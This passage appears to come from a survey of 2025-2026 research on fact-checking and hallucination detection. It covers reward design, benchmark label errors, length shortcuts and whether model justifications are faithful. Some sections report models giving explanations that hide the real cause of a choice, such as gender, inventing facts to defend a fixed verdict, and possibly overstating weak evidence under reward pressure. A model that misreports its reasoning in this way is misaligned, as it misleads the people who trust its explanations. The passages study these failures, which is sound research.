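| Model | Accuracy, verdict reward only | Accuracy, all rewards | AVeriTeC score, verdict reward only | AVeriTeC score, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.60 | 68.80 | 34.40 | 47.80 |
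| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.80 | 70.20 | 31.00 | 48.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.00 | 69.60 | 39.00 | 46.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.20 | 70.28 | 35.40 | 46.40 |

The accuracy gains of 3.6 to 7.4 points are better evidence that the extra rewards help than the larger gains in the AVeriTeC score, because the models were trained on the same similarity measure that the score uses. Some of the improvement in the AVeriTeC score may come from writing questions the way AVeriTeC's annotators do. For example, if a model looked up how many litres South Africans drink and the gold answer gave the country's rank, the model's evidence would score low even if it was sound.

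Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to stage rewards, which they say let the model learn which step succeeded or failed. Their training procedure only partly supports this. It adds the three rewards into one total, compares that total with those of other attempts at the same claim, and applies the result to every word the model wrote. If good questions lead to a bad verdict, both receive the same adjustment. The extra rewards do make it easier to rank whole attempts, because two attempts with the same verdict can have different totals.

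ToE rewards each search separately. A small network chooses where to look next, for example Wikipedia, scientific papers or social media. Another network estimates how likely the claim is to be true and how reliable that estimate is. The reward for a search is roughly

gain in reliability + 0.5 × change in estimated truth − 0.01

with small bonuses for new evidence and authoritative sources. If a search raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers the estimated truth from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.39 before bonuses.

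The search reward depends on the reliability estimate, which the second network learned from a language model's ratings, so it needs neither gold evidence nor the gold verdict. Several pages that repeat the same falsehood could raise that estimate and earn a reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did test ToE on false claims that they had rewritten to be more convincing or backed with planted passages. On samples of 50 claims, ToE with DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 64% of them, compared with 40% for the best alternative.

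Another way to judge a single step is to compare the facts that successful and unsuccessful attempts found. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) groups facts with the same meaning, uses several attempts at one question to estimate how useful each group is, and rewards the steps that found useful facts. Models trained this way answered questions better than models trained on final answers alone, particularly when a question needed several facts. The experiments didn't cover fact-checking, where one fact that refutes a claim can be more valuable than several that support it.

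### Rewarding evidence without a gold list

Veri-R1 and ProFact need annotators to record the right evidence first, which is expensive, and the recorded evidence is always incomplete. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and writes a report with evidence on both sides. Another copy of the same base model reads each cited abstract and estimates the probability that the report is right about whether the abstract supports or refutes the claim. Higher probabilities increase the reward, while invented article numbers and quotations that don't match the abstract reduce it. A simple program can detect both kinds of error.

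A correct verdict earns 1 point, while strong evidence on both sides of a claim can earn nearly 2. Training therefore encourages the model to look for opposing evidence, and perhaps also to present weak opposing evidence as strong. The scoring model has to detect this, but it has no more knowledge than the model it scores.

On SciFact, which supplied the training claims, rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy from 80.10% to 89.01%, and the full reward raised it to 90.05%. The difference was larger on HealthFC, a set of health claims that the model had not trained on:

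| | HealthFC accuracy | HealthFC macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.34 | 70.28 |
| Verdict reward only | 72.17 | 66.10 |
| Full reward | 77.37 | 73.59 |

Verdict-only training lowered macro-F1 on an unfamiliar dataset, as it had with OpenFC on ClaimPlus. It also slightly lowered the quality of the cited evidence, whereas training with the full reward raised it. That result held when GPT-4o scored the evidence instead of the Qwen model. However, these tests included only supported and refuted claims, so they don't show whether the model can recognise when the literature doesn't settle a question.

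The methods differ in what they reward and in who or what decides that it is good:

| Method | Verdict reward | Other main rewards | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veri-R1 | Yes, reduced if gold evidence is missing | Choosing exactly the right evidence | Annotators' evidence lists |
| OpenFC | Yes | A short search, after a minimum of four calls | Other attempts at the same claim |
| ProFact | Yes | Good questions and answers | Annotators' wording |
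| PubMed model | Yes | Convincing abstracts and genuine quotations | A language model and the abstracts |
| ToE's search network | No | Searches that increase reliability | A network trained on a language model's ratings |

No study has trained the same model with all of these rewards on the same claims, so the published scores can't be used to rank them. For a fixed collection with carefully annotated evidence, Veri-R1's reward is the most direct, because it makes credit for the verdict depend on finding the evidence. On the open web, where nobody can list every good source, it is more practical to check quotations against the pages they came from. This catches invented evidence without penalising a model for finding a different page from the annotator's. But a model can quote the right page accurately without having used the quotation to reach its verdict.

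## Wrong labels and incomparable scores in detection benchmarks, 2025 to 2026

A detector's correct verdict can be scored as an error when the gold label is wrong, as with FactCHD's label for Zambia. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to measure how many of detectors' apparent errors come from such labels.

### An audit of 1,749 examples

Seo and colleagues sampled examples from 14 benchmarks: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, plus HoVer, SciFact and CoverBench. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. They first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. This step removed about 42% of the examples. Si and colleagues later used Seo and colleagues' cleaned data to test FaithLens.

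Each remaining example took about four minutes to check by hand, so Seo and colleagues used language models to narrow the search. Four models judged all 1,749 examples. The researchers kept an example for review if at least one model's verdict differed from the label and three further checks by language models found no fault in that model's reasoning. Two annotators examined each of the resulting 344 examples. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong in the other 68.

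Many ambiguous examples depended on information missing from the document, such as a person's full name. Others involved vague wording, rounding or outside knowledge. In one example, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for Manchester United, but a reader who doesn't follow football might reasonably find the statement unsupported.

These rates put a ceiling on the scores. A perfect detector would disagree with all 117 wrong labels and perhaps half of the ambiguous ones, which gives it an accuracy of about 89%. Cleaning the data also changed the ranking of the models, shown here with their macro-F1 scores:

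| Model | Original labels | After cleaning | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1 version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, R1 version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

After cleaning, o1 was 14.6 points short of a perfect score, down from 27.3. Taken at face value, these figures mean that wrong or debatable labels caused nearly half of its apparent failure.

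That probably overstates the effect, because the annotators saw an example only if at least one model's verdict differed from its label. Where all four models' verdicts matched a wrong label, it stayed in the data. The procedure therefore mostly removes failures of models that resemble those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 and the R1 models may well produce similar verdicts. The last column of the table is consistent with this. On the ambiguous examples, o1 did far worse than random guessing, so its verdicts must have differed systematically from the original annotators' labels. MiniCheck's fall to fifth place may partly result from this selection. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks.

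### When two models disagree with the label

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare news summaries with their articles in two collections, QAGS-C (235 items) and SummEval (1,600 items). For each summary, each model gave a reason and quoted an unsupported span, or answered "none". Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the benchmark's label did not all agree, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

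Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71.4% of cases on QAGS-C and 87.3% on SummEval. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reviewers sided with both models | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Models reported an error, label did not | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Models reported no error, label did | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Total | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |

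The reviewers were the paper's first and last authors, and they saw the models' reasons and quoted spans before deciding. They accepted 43 of the 44 errors that both models reported but only 27 of the 40 summaries that both models cleared, possibly because a quoted phrase gave them something specific to confirm and an answer of "none" did not. Another possible explanation is that the original annotators had missed the errors that both models reported.

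When GPT-5 Mini was alone in disagreeing, the reviewers sided with it in 4 of 22 cases, compared with 26 of 35 for Gemini. But GPT-5 Mini had mostly found no error in those cases, while Gemini had mostly reported one, so a tendency among the reviewers to accept reported errors could explain both results.

The tie-breaking rule also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the verdict was decided by a majority of five votes, one each for the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. In such cases, if both models disagreed with the label, the models' verdict prevailed by three votes to two.

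With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.66% to 96.17% and GPT-5 Mini's from 85.96% to 90.21%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, at 3.80 and 2.34 points, and these estimates assume that the 142 unreviewed cases would have had the same results as the reviewed ones. A second group of reviewers who saw only the articles and summaries would have shown how much the models' reasons influenced the reviewers who saw them.

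### Reviews that contradict each other

Correcting a benchmark's labels can make them stricter or more lenient. When Atasoy and colleagues reviewed QAGS-C, the share of summaries labeled as containing a hallucination rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. When Seo and colleagues audited AggreFact-CNN, another set of news summaries, the number of "unsupported" labels fell from 47 to 21. The original labels may have been too lenient in the first set and too strict in the second, or the two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers used their own definitions of hallucination and tended to choose that label at any sign of inconsistency.

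The results for RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents, differ more. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, report that a new annotation of 408 answers raised the number of false spans from 86 to 865. They also re-annotated 2,675 answers themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. But in Seo and colleagues' sample of 100 RAGTruth statements, the total for each label changed only because they set aside seven examples as ambiguous. Part of the difference may come from counting spans rather than statements, since one statement can contain several false spans.

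The choice of labels also affects how much better one detector looks than another. On the 408 answers, Yu and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best competitor. On their re-annotated set, the scores were 0.845 and 0.724, so the system's lead was about a third as large.

All of these reviews concern faithfulness to a document. Labels about the world can also become wrong when the facts change. Bang and colleagues examined TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. One of its gold answers is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark appeared. They estimate that over 200 of Llama-3.1-405B's answers, about a quarter of the test set, counted as wrong but could have been right. Some of these cases come from the scoring method, which compares the probabilities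 of fixed answers, rather than from faulty gold answers.

### Labels based on shared words

In many tests of consistency methods, no person labels the answers. Instead, a program compares each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, one of the word-overlap scores in FactCHD's ExpMatch, and labels it a hallucination if the score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One word matches, so

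ROUGE-L = 2 × 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.29

and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the answer is "1 October 1989", two of three words match, the score is 0.67, and the wrong answer counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* replaced these labels with judgements by GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human labels on a sample of 200 answers. With the new labels, the AUROC of one detector, which uses only the model's word probabilities, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on a Mistral model's answers to real Google queries. This is a drop of 31% relative to the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

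ROUGE-L favours any detector whose score depends on length, because longer answers share a smaller part of their words with a short reference. Repeating an answer's sentences four times raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, even though repetition changes none of the facts.

### Telling false answers by their length

Better labels do not help if the true and false texts look different. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report that false answers in HaluEval's question-answering data average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer, covering negation, hedging, length and word variety. Without the question as input, it reached an AUROC of 0.973.

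TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, had already advised researchers not to use HaluEval. The analysis behind that post applied a single rule to each part of the benchmark, which calls an answer false if it is longer than a fixed cut-off:

| Accuracy in per cent | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Best length cut-off | 93.3 | 82.6 | 67.4 |

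The cut-offs were the best ones for these same answers, so the rule's scores are slightly inflated. Even so, a detector could beat ChatGPT on all three parts without knowing any facts. ChatGPT's low scores suggest that it was not using this shortcut, so they are still some evidence of its weakness in 2023. A high score from a detector tuned on HaluEval is much harder to interpret, because the detector may have learned the shortcut.

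Later benchmarks have the same problem. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and the six features reach an AUROC of 0.971 on these. They reach 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark with false answers written by a model, and 0.715 on the current two-choice version of TruthfulQA. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports a similar length difference in a financial dataset of 15,443 answer pairs, where false answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

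Models also tend to write more when they make ordinary mistakes, so length is not only an artefact of prompting. In the tests with GPT-4o mini's labels, *The Illusion of Progress* reported an average AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.773 for a Llama model and 0.732 for Mistral, compared with 0.721 and 0.713 for the average length of a model's sampled answers. A detector that relies on length could therefore be useful, but it would flag long answers that are true and miss short ones that are false.

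The cue can also reverse. In TruthfulQA, longer answers and answers with a negation are more often true, because many of them correct a misconception. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of the benchmark's answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and more hedged and the true one was a bare statement. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they removed the 314 training pairs that taught the cues most strongly, its score rose to 45.0%. A random selection of the same size gave no such improvement. The effect varied by model, and the classifier based on one Qwen model scored about the same with either training set.

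### What natural and synthetic errors test

Belikova and Rykov compare hallucination benchmarks along three axes: where the errors come from, which types of error the labels distinguish, and what unit receives a label. On the first axis, natural benchmarks consist of ordinary model outputs that are checked for errors afterwards. Synthetic benchmarks, such as HaluEval, contain errors created on purpose. Semi-natural benchmarks fall between the two and contain genuine errors collected under conditions that make errors likely, such as withholding a document that the model needs.

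With synthetic errors, a benchmark designer can test a detector on a particular kind of mistake, such as wrong dates, as often as needed, even if that kind is rare in ordinary use. But the results may not carry over to the errors that models make unprompted. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks with natural errors. HalluJudge, the detector trained on HalluDial, had shown a similar gap between requested and unprompted errors. Chen and colleagues also point out that synthetic labels can be wrong, since a model asked for a false answer may write a true one, and the supposedly correct texts may contain unnoticed errors.

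Tests on natural errors better predict how a detector will perform in use, provided the test resembles that use. The frequency and form of these errors depend on the models and tasks that produced them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that hallucinations in RAGTruth are much more common when models turn structured data into text than in the other tasks. A detector can therefore improve its score by recognising the task.

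Selection can distort natural data too. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues wanted annotators to find more errors in TRIVIA+, one of the two natural benchmarks in their comparison, so they kept only questions on which a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. This filter also favours long answers, as the Paris example shows. Because of this selection, the 35% share of hallucinations in TRIVIA+ is not an estimate of how often the models err.

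### Different error types and different units

HaluEval's labels record only whether a text contains a hallucination. RAGTruth's labels separate conflicts with the source from additions that have no basis in it, and obvious cases from subtle ones. If a benchmark gives all errors the same label and most of them are unsupported additions, a detector could miss nearly every contradiction and still score well.

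Third, benchmarks differ in the unit they score, which can be a whole response, a claim or a span. Results may not be comparable even among benchmarks that score spans. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities (such as names and dates) or sentences.

An invented example shows how such a range can arise. Suppose a response contains the sentence "Apollo 11 landed safely in July 1968", and its only error is the year, which should be 1969. A detector marks "landed safely in July 1968", which is 26 characters including spaces.

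| Unit | Gold annotation | What the detector marked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | The 4 in "1968" | 26, of which 4 are correct | 0.27 |
| Words | "1968" | 5, of which 1 is correct | 0.33 |
| Entities | "July 1968" | "July 1968" | 1.00 |
| Sentences | The whole sentence | The same sentence | 1.00 |

The first score, for example, is 2 × 4 / (26 + 4). The detector found the error, but its score is lower when measured in finer units because it also flagged true words.

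People don't agree on these boundaries either. Belikova and Rykov analysed 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps the separate markings of about 11 annotators per output. In 22.3% of the 6,280 pairs of differing markings they compared, one annotator's marking lay inside the other's.

They then treated each annotator in turn as if that person were a detector. They scored the annotator's spans against the text that most of the others had marked, and again against all the text that any of the others had marked:

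| Measure | Against the majority | Against all marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact spans, F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Characters, F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

A human annotator gets a character F1 of only about 0.65 against the consensus of the other annotators, so a detector with the same score matches that consensus about as well as a person does.

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely within a gold span, and its recall is the share of gold spans that contain at least one predicted span. A prediction narrower than the annotation therefore counts as correct, but a wider one does not. In the Apollo example, the detector would score 0 if the gold span were "1968". If the detector had marked only the year and the annotator the longer phrase, it would score 1.

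The measure is easy to exploit. Marking one character in each gold span earns a perfect score, although it covers on average only 3.1% of the false text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend also reporting a measure of character overlap.

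## Whether the written justification supports and drives the verdict, 2025 to 2026

Better gold labels show only whether a verdict is right. The written justification raises three more questions: whether it is true and supports the verdict, whether it influenced the verdict, and whether it helps a reader notice when the verdict is wrong.

Suppose a detector rejects the claim that the Pyrenees are higher than the Alps and cites the heights of Mont Blanc and Aneto. Both heights can be correct even if the detector would have returned the same verdict without them. If it had wrongly accepted the claim, it might have invented heights to match, and a reader could easily have believed them. ExpMatch counts shared words, and FaithLens's explanation reward depends on whether a small model returns the right label. Neither measures separately whether a justification is accurate, whether it drove the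 verdict, and whether it convinces a reader.

### Comparing models' reasoning with experts' reasoning

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) examined whether the reasoning behind correct verdicts is sound. They used 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study it cites. The fact-checking site Health Feedback had published an expert review of every claim. They gave three models each claim and the full study. They then split each explanation that came with a correct verdict into separate arguments, one for each type of reasoning error the explanation identified, such as a hasty generalisation.

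An argument matched the expert's if it named the same type of error and three language models judged the content similar enough. If an argument didn't match, Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether the study supported it and whether it was relevant and sufficient for the verdict.

| Per cent | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a correct verdict | 74.6 | 44.6 | 73.4 |
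| Arguments that matched the expert's | 19.0 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| Different but valid arguments | 62.7 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| Rejected arguments | 18.3 | 13.1 | 19.7 |

Most of the valid arguments differed from the expert's. For a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified only a hasty generalisation, while a model also pointed out that the claim omitted relevant evidence. But between 13% and 20% of the arguments failed the checks, even though each came with a correct verdict.

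These shares depend partly on one author's judgement. That author reviewed the arguments that an automatic check had marked as unsupported, knowing which model had written each one. The review raised the share of Qwen's arguments counted as new and supported by the study from 49.6% to 81.1%. The three tested models also judged relevance and sufficiency.

The models rejected the claims even more often without a study to read: 84.9% of the time for GPT-5, 82.1% for Qwen and 76.6% for Claude. These verdicts may come from published reviews in the training data, or from a general tendency to reject health claims, which is always correct in this test because none of the claims are true. In either case, the study cited in an explanation may have had little effect on the verdict.

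### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

One way to test whether a detail in a question influenced a model's answer is to change that detail and ask again. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5 choosing between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

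For each factor in a question, they measure a causal effect, which is how far the distribution of answers moves when the factor changes:

effect = Σ p′(y) ln( p′(y) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the original probability of answer y and p′(y) is its probability after the change. If a factor has several alternative values, the paper averages the effect over them. For the gender swap, the effect is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or 0.42, where 0 means no change. The paper then measures how often the explanations present the same factor as a reason, which is 0% for gender. It counts explanations as faithful if the two measures correlate across all the factors.

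A gap between a model's verdict and its written justification is not surprising. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. It also cautions against drawing conclusions from a single run, because a model's explanations vary.

### Fixing the verdict and letting a model fill in the justification

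An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so earlier words can influence later ones but not the reverse. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, and each new word can depend on every word already in place. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) used this property to test both whether the justification influences the verdict and whether the verdict influences the justification. Devasier gave LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, claims from AVeriTeC with their gold evidence, and had it return "supported" or "refuted" with a short justification.

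In one test, the model had to write a justification around a wrong verdict that was fixed in place. Another language model then classified the justifications. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the correct one. In 37% it defended the wrong verdict with faulty reasoning, in 13% it did so with invented facts, and the remaining 6% had other faults. The verdict could therefore shape the justification, but the evidence often outweighed it.

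The companion test went from justification to verdict. Devasier took the justifications from the first test, masked words that give away the verdict, such as "true" and "refuted", and had the model fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications, compared with 97.1% with AVeriTeC's human-written ones. One claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence contained no date, but the altered justification gave it as 26 September, and the model returned "refuted".

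The 57.3% accuracy combines 73.4% on refuted claims with only 17.2% on supported ones. These figures imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have scored that much. With the altered justifications, the model answered "refuted" for 83% of the true claims and 73% of the false ones, so it had lost nearly all ability to tell them apart.

The masked words may account for part of this loss. Devasier notes that a justification for "refuted" still contains clues such as "hoax" after masking, while one for "supported" loses most of its signal. It is unclear whether he masked the human-written justifications in the same way. Masking the model's own unaltered justifications would have shown how much the missing words mattered.

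### How an early verdict can still depend on the text

When LLaDA ran without interference, it filled in the verdict within the first few steps, even if the prompt asked for the justification first. Most of the justification had not been written by then, so it can't have produced the verdict. This seems to conflict with the companion test, where the verdict clearly depended on the text.

The difference is in what is already on the page. Normally the model fills in the verdict first, and the words that come later can no longer change it. If the verdict stays blank while the justification grows, each new word can alter which verdict the model favours. Devasier tested this by keeping the verdict blank until a given share of the justification was in place:

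| Share of justification written first | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 71.9% |

The model often favoured the right verdict early, then switched as mistakes accumulated in the justification. At 90%, it did barely better than a detector that always answers "refuted". The result was stable at 25% because the first words are mostly formatting.

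This doesn't show that reasoning first is generally harmful, because LLaDA filled in a verdict early when unconstrained, and forcing it to wait is an unusual way to run it. Among models that write from left to right, putting the justification first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 89.5% to 88.0%. Si and colleagues also found that explaining first made little or no difference to the scores of the general models they compared with FaithLens. These comparisons don't show that the text had no influence, since individual verdicts can change while the overall score stays similar.

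### Rationalisation in model judges

Language models also grade other models' explanations, and their reasons for a grade can be equally unreliable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect such judges. In the main set-up, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was better in content. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters picked one as better or declared a tie, and explained why.

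Each judge evaluated the pair without labels, with one summary labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of older software, with these labels swapped, and with an uninformative badge. In a final condition, the judge gave its verdict with the swapped labels and then received the original ones. The texts never changed, so a verdict based on them should have stayed the same.

When the judges gave a verdict directly, they changed it in 76% to 85% of cases after seeing the new labels. When they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they still changed it in 76% to 82% of cases. A procedure that Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference lowered the rate to between 5% and 22%. The judge first writes notes that quote the texts, and then has to base its scores and verdict on those notes, which it cannot edit.

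Part of this improvement comes from ties. Without labels, judges that gave a direct verdict almost never declared a tie, although the summaries were equivalent. With locked notes, they declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases, and a judge that has correctly found no difference has less reason to switch sides. Locked notes also helped when one summary was padded with redundant text. The padding shifted at most 2% of verdicts with locked notes, 4% to 11% with direct verdicts, and 9% to 14% when judges considered the four criteria. Considering the criteria made judges more susceptible to padding than giving a direct verdict did, perhaps because they counted the extra words as completeness.

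Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly when the labels changed but the verdict did not, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the explanations would be close to opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two short texts defending the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The verdict changes are easier to interpret, though the paper gives no confidence intervals and covers only comparisons of summaries.

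### Error verifiability

A justification can help a reader whether or not it drove the verdict. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define error verifiability as the degree to which a justification helps a reader judge whether an answer is right. To compute their measure, v_bal, they divide answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly before seeing the justification. They then find the share of each group that the reader judges correctly with the justification, and average the four shares.

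Suppose a detector returns 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right:

| Verdict | Reader's first judgement | Number | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Right | Rejects it | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Right | Accepts it | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

v_bal = (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.675

The justifications raise the reader's overall accuracy from 85% to 93%, but the reader catches four of the ten wrong verdicts, down from five. A reader who accepts every verdict would be right 90% of the time and have a v_bal of 0.5.

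Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as readers and tested answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. More accurate models often had lower verifiability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 77.9% and a verifiability score (v_bal) of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 had an accuracy of 95.9% and a score of 0.569. With Llama's justifications, the readers detected 59.5% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, compared with 7.3% with DeepSeek's.

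This comparison exaggerates the problem. DeepSeek got only about eight of the 200 questions wrong, and a strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Some may come from faulty gold answers. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, Llama 4 Maverick was 90.3% accurate on the competition problems of MATH500 and had the highest v_bal there, 0.833.

Zhu and colleagues followed two models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, from pretraining to their final versions. Between those two points, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four benchmarks, although the paper describes verifiability as stagnant. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little or reversed part of it. In every case, the readers became better at recognising right answers but also wrongly accepted more of the errors they had caught when shown no justification.

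Two methods improved verifiability by adding information. In one, reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with other responses to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out disagreements. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics but lowered it on TruthfulQA for two of three models. Like SelfCheckGPT, the method can't expose an error that all the responses share.

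In oracle-rephrase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks each claim in the justification, and another model inserts visible notes where a claim is wrong or impossible to verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on general knowledge questions. The method in effect adds a second detector, whose verdicts the reader has to rely on. Clearer formatting, simpler language and hedging did not reliably help.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on mathematics answers. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with a justification, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The students could work out many answers themselves, which users of a fact-checking system often can't.

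### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

A 2023 experiment gives the clearest evidence of the harm that a wrong explanation can do. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge claims that their authors had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT explained its verdicts with the help of Wikipedia passages, and 78% of the verdicts were right. These are the participants' accuracies in per cent, according to whether ChatGPT's verdict on the claim was right:

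| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73 | 56 |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it judged claims less accurately than people who had no help. Showing them the passages as well helped little, although they spent about as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages. Overall, accuracy was nearly the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but people took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half.

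Whether explanations or passages are better depends on how often the detector is right. If people kept behaving as the table shows, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages once the detector's accuracy passed about 70%. Many current detectors exceed that on at least some tests. But readers would still do worse with the detector's explanation on the claims it gets wrong.

Showing participants arguments for both sides reduced the harm but also made correct verdicts less useful, because ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT argued that Wikipedia's evidence supported this ranking, when he was fifth, and some participants believed it.

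People who resisted a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave the same places. A more fluent model would presumably contradict itself less often, making its errors harder to notice.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar test with difficult science and mathematics problems. Each of 125 participants judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Without an explanation, participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers. They accepted 58.0% when shown an argument for the answer, 54.0% when shown the model's full reasoning and 46.9% when shown arguments for and against.

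The paper concludes that both one-sided arguments and full reasoning make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but its figures support this only weakly. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose only from 54.2% to 58.0%. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the smaller rise could easily be chance. The benefit of two-sided arguments is also uncertain, but it agrees with the 2023 result.

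### Whether a justification needs to have caused the verdict

A justification can be useful even if it played no part in producing the verdict. If it quotes a record that dates Barrett's confirmation to 26 October, a reader can settle the matter by checking the record, however the detector reached its verdict. Many of the models' arguments in *Beyond Verdicts* were valid on the evidence in the study, although the models could often reach the verdict without that evidence. Whether the justification influenced the verdict matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the detector on the next claim, because a reason that didn't influence one verdict is a poor guide to others.

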